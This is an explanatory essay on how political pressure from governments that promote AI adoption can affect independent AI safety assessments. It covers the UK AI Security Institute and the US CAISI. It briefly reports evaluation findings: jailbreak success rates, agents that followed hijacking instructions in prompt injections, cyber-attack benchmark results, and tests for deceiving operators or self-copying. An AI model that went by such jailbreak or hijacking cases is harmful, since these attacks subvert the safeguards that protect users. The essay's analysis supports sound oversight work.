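# Keeping AI safety assessments independent when governments are pushing for adoption

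## What is an independent AI safety assessment, and who carries one out?

In July 2026 the British government moved the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems for danger, into the Cabinet Office, the department that now also leads the drive to get civil servants using AI. Ministers said in *Machinery of Government changes* that they were moving AISI and the adoption team for the same reason, to achieve a "step change" in the public sector's use of AI. Similarly, the US Commerce Department runs both the federal AI testing centre, CAISSI (earlier the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI), and programmes that help sell American AI abroad.

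In both arrangements, the people who judge whether an AI system is dangerous work under people with a stake in the answer, though this isn't evidence that anyone has distorted a finding.

A safety assessment is a technical judgement of what harm an AI system could do and how well its safeguards work. The evaluator is the person or body that makes the judgement, and the developer is the company that built the system.

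### What goes into an assessment

The most familiar part of an assessment is the capability test, in which evaluators give the model tasks that would matter if a criminal or a hostile state were using it, and record how far it gets. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists the abilities the British government most wanted to measure when it founded AISI. They included helping with cybercrime, dangerous biology and chemistry, and disinformation, along with abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

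Assessors often report their results as comparisons. The AI Security Institute recently assessed two open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On cyber tasks, they did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The lag matters because nobody can recall a downloadable model once it is out, but the comparison doesn't establish whether four months is long enough for defenders to prepare.

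Evaluators also attack the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should make a model refuse dangerous requests. They may use automated attacks or skilled people, and may target the whole product or a single component. In 2023 the department conceded that existing safeguards could not stop a determined attacker.

The least visible part is the review of the developer's own evidence. A company may say that it keeps its model files secure, or that its staff halt a release when a test goes badly, but questioning the model can't show whether that is true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators who look only at the model make an "abstraction error" by mistaking one component for the whole risk. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and a model used only inside the company can still do damage there. Brundage and colleagues therefore want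 auditors to see training processes, computing budgets and governance records, and to interview staff.

Such a review deserves less confidence the more the evaluator had to take on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". Evaluators at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. Practice at the time reached the first level at best, and the top two were not yet feasible, so no outside evaluator could rule out that a developer had misled it in an important way.

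Assessments are also limited because a model's failure at a task is weaker evidence than its success. If a model breaks into a test network, then it can break into networks like that one. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or run out of time. The department's founding paper for AISI calls the second possibility the "evaluation-capability gap", and the department rightly decided because of it that the institute would not designate any system as "safe". A favourable assessment therefore always rests partly on a judgement that the evaluators tried hard enough. It also goes out of date, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion which was accurate on the day can mislead within days or weeks.

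An assurance claim is a public statement that a system has been checked and is safe enough for some use. It nearly always goes further than the assessment behind it. The assessment might show that the assessors tried certain attacks for three weeks and none worked, but someone else has usually made the judgment that the system is safe enough.

### Assessing a risk and deciding to accept it

Suppose evaluators conclude that a model would give moderately skilled hackers real help, and that it would also let hospitals read scans faster. Whether to allow the model depends on how much the harm counts against the benefit, who would experience each, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Expertise in machine learning doesn't answer those questions. An elected government has a better claim to answer them than a testing institute does, because the people who will live with the result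 can vote the government out. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made roughly this claim in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

AISI's founders drew the line in the same place. The institute is not a regulator, and it has no responsibility for release decisions.

A minister who reads an alarming assessment and approves the system anyway has not necessarily done anything improper. The decision may be a bad one, but voters and opponents can see what risk the minister accepted and argue about it. If the minister gets the assessment softened first, the public believes the risk was small, when in fact it was large and the government thought it worth taking. The case for letting politicians decide whether to accept a risk therefore depends on their not interfering with the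 assessment.

This line is less clear than it sounds, because someone also has to choose what to assess. In the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also told CAISI's parent agency, which writes the government's guide to managing AI risks, to remove the guide's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. British priorities have changed too. In 2023, under a Conservative government, AISI's list included bias and discrimination. Under Labour, the AI Security Institute's website left both out of its research areas, though it gave only examples.

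It is normal for a government to choose which questions an assessment covers, and doing so doesn't change the findings. But the record can still be misleading, because evaluators won't report a problem they never looked for. Outsiders judging a clean assessment should first check what the evaluators were allowed to look for.

### Independent from whom?

Most bodies that assess AI describe themselves as independent, and most are independent of at least one interested party, though not necessarily of all of them. The founding paper for AISI promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but did not promise independence from political pressure. In the same paper, the department said that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI in Britain. Brundage and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which auditors should be free from both commercial and political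 influence.

It helps to ask separately about ministers, developers and funders.

Ministers matter most to government evaluators, since they can appoint and reassign staff and reorganise the evaluators themselves. Ministers' teams and evaluators sometimes share staff too. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the unit that drives overall AI strategy and is meant to "unlock the opportunities" in it. A good argument for this is that ministers ought to have safety expertise at hand when they make strategy. But it also means that a senior figure at the evaluator advises the people whose plans its findings could upset.

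Developers also have leverage over government evaluators, because they control access to the models. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that most such institutes depend on companies granting access voluntarily, often without including the model's internal workings. A company that dislikes how it was treated can offer less access next time. Few people know how to do this work, and many of them learned it at the developers. AISI's website, for example, advertises leaders who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring from developers is probably unavoidable if the tests are to be good.

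An assessor's funder may not be a separate party from the government or the developer. The government funds AISI, so pressure from its funder is the same as pressure from ministers. A private auditor is often paid by the developer.

Each of these kinds of independence can be formal, actual, or both. Formal independence consists of protections written into law or contract, such as fixed terms, a separate budget and the right to publish. Actual independence is how far an evaluator's findings are unaffected by what its superiors or funders want. Anyone can check formal independence by reading the documents, but actual independence has to be inferred from the evaluator's conduct. An evaluator can have one without the other. A body with strong legal protections may have timid leaders, while a unit deep inside a ministry may report candidly for years because its minister allows it.

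On 30 November 2026 AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a warning from its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Its publication counts for something, because a government keen on AI adoption can't have welcomed that warning. But Burnham himself had asked the institute to publish the letter, and he quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day in support of the international agreement he wants from Britain's G20 presidency. This is good evidence that he will release a warning he can use, but much weaker evidence that he would release one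 that embarrassed him. If such a warning had been withheld, outsiders would probably not know.

### Who does the assessing

Developers' own safety teams do a large share of the assessment work. They have the best access and can test a model while it is still in training. But they work for the company that wants to sell it, and in 2023 the British government complained that nobody outside the companies could verify their results.

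Governments then set up their own institutes, and by 2024 the UK, the US, Japan, Canada and Singapore each had one. Their particular advantage is that only a government can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons or intelligence methods. The UK's AISI, among the best resourced, reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The European Union's AI Office differs because it is a regulator, with a legal right to demand information from developers and the power to punish them.

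Private auditors work under contract, as accountants do. Brundage and colleagues want many more of them, but report that contracts are currently negotiated case by case, outsiders rarely see the terms, and developers can influence what the auditor examines, when the work happens, and what gets published. Their proposed remedies include disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers.

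Non-profit evaluators such as METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do without human help, have no shareholders to satisfy. They still need funding, and they need the developer's permission for their most useful work.

International panels mostly don't test anything. The main one grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, where the participating countries backed a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its writers summarise existing research, with advice from a panel of government representatives, and make no policy recommendations. Many governments with different interests comment on the text, so it is hard for any one of them to slant it. But a panel of this kind can't tell a minister whether the model due out next month is dangerous.

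### What an adoption campaign is

An adoption campaign is an organised government effort to get a technology used widely and soon. Several governments now have one for AI.

The American campaign is the most explicit. In its July 2025 plan, the administration identified slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, as the bottleneck and asked for a "try-first" culture across industry. The same plan gave CAISI much of its testing work. The campaign has since spread to exports of AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence", or SI. The Commerce Department is setting up the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) as the main gateway for selling American systems abroad. In November 2026 it announced a deal to export tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal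 with Qatar*, 2026). It also chose a first batch of 33 export packages put together by groups of companies, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). The administration also planned to name more than two dozen "national champions" and help them sell overseas, according to Stan's *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (2026). Two of the planned champions, OpenAI and Anthropic, build the kind of model that CAISI exists to test.

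Britain's AI adoption campaign dates from the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, when the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was counting on AI for part of the economic growth he had promised. Burnham, who took over in July 2026, talks more about danger, but he has kept the machinery and split it between departments. The business department now handles AI adoption in the wider economy (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*), while adoption in the public sector sits with AISI in the Cabinet Office. Burnham chairs a new Cabinet committee that covers both the opportunities of AI and its safe management. The European Commission published its Apply AI strategy in October 2025 to speed up the use of AI in industry and public services, and the AI Office that polices developers is also part of the Commission.

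These governments may still want good assessments. The US government attributed slow adoption partly to hospitals and other large organisations distrusting the technology and lacking clear standards for managing its risks. Honest testing would help with both problems, and AISI's founders and Brundage and colleagues defend rigorous scrutiny partly as a route to wider use. Over ten years they may well be right, because a hospital that has relied on a false assurance will be slow to believe the next one. In the short term, though, a favourable assessment reassures the hospital whether or not it is correct, and a minister with a launch date to meet may have left office before anyone discovers an error.

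## How can political pressure change an assessment?

A minister can push an assessment towards a favourable result without asking anyone to falsify it, because officials make decisions before, during and after the testing that can each change the result. Most of these decisions are also ordinary parts of running a public body, which makes pressure hard to prove. A budget cut, for example, might be punishment for an unwelcome finding or might be unrelated to it.

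### From the question to the decision

The first decision in an assessment is what to test, and a government can leave out a harm it would rather not hear about. Outsiders can catch some of these omissions by comparing an evaluator's published remit from year to year, but they can't see the tests that staff proposed and a superior rejected.

Governments can also influence an assessment through staffing. They can appoint a head who shares their enthusiasm for adoption, leave posts empty, or dismiss someone whose findings they disliked. Appointments and departures are usually public, but the reasons often aren't, and people who resign may have cause to keep quiet. Staff numbers can show a loss of capacity, but not whether anyone altered a finding. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost about 219 scientists a year on average between 2016 and 2020, according to the Union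 of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023), and its research arm lost 12% of its workforce.

Budget cuts affect assessments more slowly. With less money, evaluators can't try as hard to bring out what a model can do, so cuts tend to make models look safer, even if nobody intended that. Outsiders can usually find an evaluator's total budget, but it is much harder for them to find out that money has moved between its teams.

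Political pressure can also affect how much access evaluators get. Ministers can press a company to grant more access, or let it know that they won't. Evaluators who get a week with the finished product will probably find less than those who get a month with a version stripped of its safeguards. Outsiders can check whether the evaluators disclosed which version they tested, for how long, and what the developer withheld, but they can't check what a minister told a chief executive by phone.

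Officials can also change the result by moving the pass threshold. Suppose the evaluators have decided that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and it completes 24%. If officials raise the threshold to 25%, the model passes, even though every measurement is still accurate. The change could be justified, for instance if the tasks turned out to be easier than real attacks. But outsiders can only judge the reason if the evaluators published the original threshold before they ran the test.

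By the time an assessment is written up and published, everyone involved knows the result. Officials can then soften the summary or hold the report back until after a launch. A careful reader can check for this by comparing the summary with the detailed results, and the testing date with the publication date. But to find out what an earlier draft contained, the reader needs a leak, a freedom of information request or an official inquiry.

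Some governments have rules against this kind of interference, but the US Commerce Department recently dropped one. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, the department adopted a scientific integrity policy that barred findings from being "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". The Trump administration's revision, dated 19 August 2026, leaves those words out, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The policy applies to every agency in the department, including CAISSI. The department did not answer NPR's questions about the change. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* that the National Science Foundation had removed similar language from its own policy. CAISSI's staff have therefore lost some formal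 independence, though neither report indicates that anyone has changed an AI finding.

Finally, a government can publish an assessment and ignore it, which may be legitimate. This leaves the finding unchanged, and it is the easiest route to see, provided the assessment was published before the decision.

### Guessing what the minister wants

Pressure can also affect an assessment without anyone applying it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can happen in a firm even when the boss sincerely wants good advice.

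The post *Why Yes Men*, on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model simply. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and would like to pay an employee to work out a better one. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss can't pay for accuracy and can only pay more the closer the employee's estimate comes to the boss's own. This rewards diligence, because a careful estimate will tend to be closer to the boss's than a careless one. But it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks and shading the estimate towards it.

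Here is a toy example, with invented numbers. An adviser privately puts the chance that a model will cause serious harm at 10%, and believes that the minister expects 2%. The adviser reports a weighted average:

reported risk = w × (adviser's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (minister's expected figure)

With equal weights, w is 0.5 and the adviser reports 6%. Now consider a reader who sees the 6% and even knows that the minister expected 2%. That reader still can't work back to the 10%. If the adviser put 80% of the weight on the evidence, the private estimate was 7%. If the adviser put only 25% on it, the private estimate was 18%. The reader would have to know the weight, and the adviser may not know it either, since people can shade a judgement without noticing. (Psychologists have looked for a similar drift in experiments on forensic experts.)

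Asking more advisers doesn't necessarily solve this. A boss with several employees can also reward each of them for agreeing with the others, which gives them all a reason to find out the common view and move towards it. If four advisers then all report 6%, their reports may provide little more information than one would.

In most jobs, the truth eventually comes out. If an engineer says that a bridge will hold, we find out whether it does. With rare and severe AI harms, we often don't. If the chance of a disaster this year is 10%, then nine times out of ten nothing happens, and an adviser who said 2% looks right. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when their supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives afterwards. A minister who has staked a growth plan on AI is in much the same position as that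 supervisor.

Overcoming Bias objects that Prendergast's model is wrong about how bosses behave. In the model, a boss should hide any opinion until the last possible moment, because an employee who knows it can simply repeat it. But real bosses with yes-men tend to announce what they think. The blog suggests that they do this because they have bosses too, who will judge them partly on whether their subordinates agree with them. I see no reason to think government is different. Ministers launch adoption campaigns with speeches and targets, so an adviser hardly has to guess what they think.

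Economists disagree about whether a better contract would fix the problem. Prendergast argued that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000) that a well-designed contract can secure both hard work and truthful reports. Their result may not help much in a ministry, where the rewards that matter are promotion, reappointment and access to the minister, and contracts rarely spell out how to earn them.

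### Adoption is easy to count

Even candid evaluators can be given too little time and money if their superiors are also responsible for adoption. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a worker has several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. One example is schoolteaching, where critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the exam and sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

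In a simple version of the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The worker earns a fixed wage, plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured output on the first task and α₂ for each unit on the second. If an hour of attention produces one unit on either task, the worker puts every hour into the task with the larger bonus. When nobody can measure the second task, α₂ has to be zero, and any bonus on the first task draws attention away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a flat wage, even if there is a good measure of the first task. A flat wage only works if people will put some care into both tasks without a bonus.

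Adoption is easier to measure than safety. A minister can announce how many civil servants use an AI assistant, or how many export packages the government has approved. The best result of safety work is a harm that never happens, and nobody can count those harms or show who prevented them. Legal scholar Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) examines how this kind of difference affects government agencies. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quotes his argument that agencies "will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure" when these conflict with more measurable ones, because success on them brings fewer rewards.

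The same problem can arise inside an evaluator. If its managers must justify their budget by the number of models they test, they have a reason to prefer many quick tests to one slow investigation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. This counts against a dual mandate, in which one body must both promote an activity and judge its safety. But separating the jobs may not help much if both jobholders report to a minister whose success depends on adoption. The model is also about pay, and few civil servants are paid according to AI sales. It gives a reason to expect safety work to get less attention, but it doesn't estimate how much less.

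### What government scientists report

Surveys give some idea of how often government scientists experience pressure, although the answers come from a small minority of those invited.

*Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey emailed to 63,248 people at 16 US agencies in early 2018, of whom 4,211 (6.67%) replied. Of the EPA respondents, 65% had noticed money and staff time moving away from politically contentious work, compared with 20% at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Political appointees were named as one of the greatest barriers to science-based decisions by 60% of EPA respondents but only 10% at the FDA, where many praised the commissioner, Scott Gottlieb. Both agencies served the same president, so the people he put in charge seem to have mattered a great deal.

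The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that also helped to run the 2018 survey, carried out another in autumn 2022, under Joe Biden. It invited 46,616 scientists at six agencies, and 1,828 replied (3.92%). Of those who answered the relevant questions:

- 26% said that someone had asked or told them to leave politically contentious words out of their scientific work;
- 16% said that someone had asked or told them to avoid a contentious topic;
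- 23% said that they had censored themselves without any instruction.

Many respondents were happier than in 2018. At the EPA, the share who thought that political interests hindered science-based decisions fell from 83% to 48%. But instructions about wording were roughly as common under Biden as under Trump. The share of respondents reporting them fell from 37% to 31% at the EPA, but rose from 14% to 25% at the FDA and from 30% to 36% at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Because so few people replied, and different people answered each time, small changes like the EPA's six-point drop could easily be noise.

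The newest survey is less useful for this purpose. The American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026) went out in June 2026 to over 36,000 members of ecology, evolution and marine science societies, some of whom belonged to more than one. About 3% replied, and the results use 977 of the 1,206 responses. Just over half (51%) reported a chilling effect on free speech, but only about 6%, or around 60 people, worked or had recently worked for the federal government.

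None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for government scientists as a whole, and Goldman and colleagues warn against treating their own sample as representative. People with a grievance have more reason to fill in a survey, which would make the percentages too high. But some people may be too frightened to respond, particularly when the invitation arrives at their work email address, as it did in 2022, and that would make the percentages too low. We don't know which bias is larger.

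The raw counts are more reliable. In 2022, 456 scientists said that someone had asked or told them to leave words out. If this had happened to nobody else on the mailing list, the true rate would be about 1%, but it could also be well above 26%. So the practice exists under presidents of both parties, but its frequency is unknown. Leaving out a word is also much less serious than reversing a finding, and none of the surveys covered a body that tests AI.

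### Pressure to find danger

In the yes-men model, advisers shift their estimates towards what the minister expects, so they may overstate a risk as well as understate it. If the minister expects a risk of 30%, an adviser who privately believes it is 10% and weights the two figures equally will report 20%.

Political pressure could easily change an assessment of a rival country's product. When the Trump administration told CAISI to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, the question was reasonable, but the evaluators almost certainly knew which answer the administration would prefer. Their finding may still be correct. An outsider can best check for bias by looking at whether the evaluators put American models through the same tests, with the same thresholds, and published both sets of results.

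A related case outside AI comes from the US Census Bureau. On 18 August 2026, the day before its parent department revised the integrity policy, the bureau issued a report with claims about voting by non-citizens. NPR reported that the team behind it had ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau nominated by Biden, called the publication "inappropriate influence" and said that career experts had no part in it. If Santos is right, officials didn't need to pressure the bureau's statisticians, because they could publish under the bureau's name without them. The one visible warning to readers was that the report named no authors.

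Advisers can also lean towards bad news for their own reasons. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that someone may defy a superior to look talented when nobody else can tell how good their information is. An evaluator that wants a reputation for toughness, or a larger budget, has a similar reason to overstate a danger. If a warning embarrasses the government, ministers probably didn't write it, but the evaluators still have to show the test results behind it.

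## What has happened to the US government's AI testing centre?

CAISSI has had three names since 2023 and lost two directors between April and July 2026. White House officials have reportedly ordered it to pause its public reports on AI models, and have since sought closer control of its senior staff. Nobody has produced evidence that any official altered a finding.

### From safety institute to CAISI

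Joe Biden created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute through a 2023 executive order, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards.

The institute's staff couldn't compel a developer to do anything. They depended on agreements that promised NIST access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after release. The agreements left out some leading developers and did nothing to make test results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Biden left companies free to refuse cooperation and gave the public no right to see the results, so some of the centre's present weaknesses date from his presidency.

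Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025 but kept the institute. In late May, officials planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its duties largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). A few days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre's staff would pay more attention to the commercial potential of AI but continue to test it for dangers.

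According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's current remit includes testing for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also represents American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is a mild dual mandate, because the same small staff must look for faults in American models and argue against foreign rules that might restrict them.

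### Testing Chinese models

CAISI's most openly political task was the one in the AI Action Plan, to check Chinese models for Communist Party messaging and publish evaluations "as appropriate". The first results came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI's staff had compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, using 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

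- On software and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model.
- When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
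- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones.

The last figure sounds worse than the underlying rates. In one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

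Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, so its results couldn't support a claim about foreign AI in general. The evaluators may have done their work well, but many readers probably first heard about it from Lutnick, whose department also promotes American AI exports.

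Hartford, who builds deliberately uncensored models, attacked the evaluation as a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Some of the essay is unfair. Hartford complains that CAISI left out other open models, but one of the four American models in the evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. Hartford also stresses that the evaluators found no backdoors or spyware, but NIST never claimed in its summary that they had.

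Two of Hartford's other criticisms are better. One is that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. It asked both countries' models about Chinese party narratives, which is fair in itself, but that test can only find bias in one direction, so the government's choice of question guaranteed that only a Chinese model could look bad.

Hartford also objects to CAISI's private benchmarks, because outsiders can't reproduce the results. CAISI has reason to keep some tests private, because developers may train their models on public ones, deliberately or by accident. But readers then have to trust the evaluators more.

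CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, shows how much this can matter. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the evaluators treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. They gave each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumed that:

probability that model i solves task j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results. On its reporting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the Chinese lag at about eight months, compared with the two months or so suggested by the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

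The lag depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each subject gets. Evaluators who wanted China to look further behind could pick tasks that widen it. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance, which would prevent this. Its July assessment of another Chinese model gives that claim some support, because it reused eight of the nine benchmarks.

The May evaluation also found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result that was probably unwelcome to Lutnick. The 2025 release had emphasised that DeepSeek's models cost more.

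### Burns, Fall and Order 14409

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article arguing for a stronger centre. The article partly attributes the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Earlier that year, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

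A director who recently worked for a developer may have a conflict of interest, because the centre tests that company's models and its rivals'. But when Burns got the job, officials knew where he had worked. They also kept Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who used to work at OpenAI. Whatever the motive for removing Burns, any successor now knows that the White House can end the appointment within a week.

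Chris Fall took over the same month. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no reason. Transformer also reported that CAISI was still testing frontier models, so the agreements may still have been in force. But the deletion made it harder for outsiders to know what the companies had promised.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence.

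The order gave CAISI very little to do. Trump put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the process, and told them to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The NSA's director decides which models are covered and must consult other officials, none of whom are from Commerce.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those who gave the instruction. Asked about it, a White House spokeswoman said only that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Some officials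 complained that a new group would repeat CAISI's work.

There is a reasonable security case for what the administration did. Anthropic's Mythos model had caused alarm about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Attackers could learn from a detailed public report on such a model which system to use and which safeguards to attack. The NSA also knows things about hacking that CAISI can't use in unclassified tests. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the administration presented the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep America's lead in AI.

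But this is a better argument for removing dangerous details than for withholding whole reports. Evaluators can publish the share of attacks that succeeded without explaining how to carry them out, and CAISI had been doing so for months.

### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

In mid-June, less than two weeks after Trump signed an order built on voluntary cooperation, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models it considered dangerous, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The newsletter item *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes the controls as limiting access to citizens, and reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

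CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence. Although the Commerce Department formally took the decision, Transformer attributes it to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks. Politico's list of the officials involved in the first discussions included Lutnick and Cairncross but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday, but according to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's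 GPT-5.6.

This account relies heavily on anonymous sources, and CAISI's advice could have reached the president's advisers without a reporter hearing of it. If the account is right, the government gave little weight to its own evaluators, rather than interfering with their assessment, when it made its most drastic decision about an AI model.

The administration restricted a leading American product, which also doesn't fit the idea that a government that wants adoption always plays down danger. Anthropic was out of favour, but outsiders can't tell how much that mattered, because the government published no assessment to judge the decision against.

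### What the centre published afterwards

The order to stop publishing worried members of both parties. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports helped American researchers and allowed it to warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

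CAISI published another model report less than three weeks later, on 17 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI had finished the assessment on 8 July. It isn't known whether Budd's letter influenced the publication.

On 23 July CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The timing was useful because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. The evaluators tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

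The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never used one to gain full control over what the program ran, while the best models did so with 20 of them on average. However, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to exploit the flaws.

These results were preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a way in that was put there deliberately, and the evaluators based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark. They also switched off some safeguards on the American models to see their full abilities, so the comparison isn't between the products customers use. They disclosed all of this, so readers can judge the result.

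Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the White House had "ousted" Burns and Fall, why the testing agreements had gone from the website, and why officials had blocked CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His complaint about blocked reports was too broad, because his letter quotes the Kimi K3 assessment that CAISI had released three weeks earlier.

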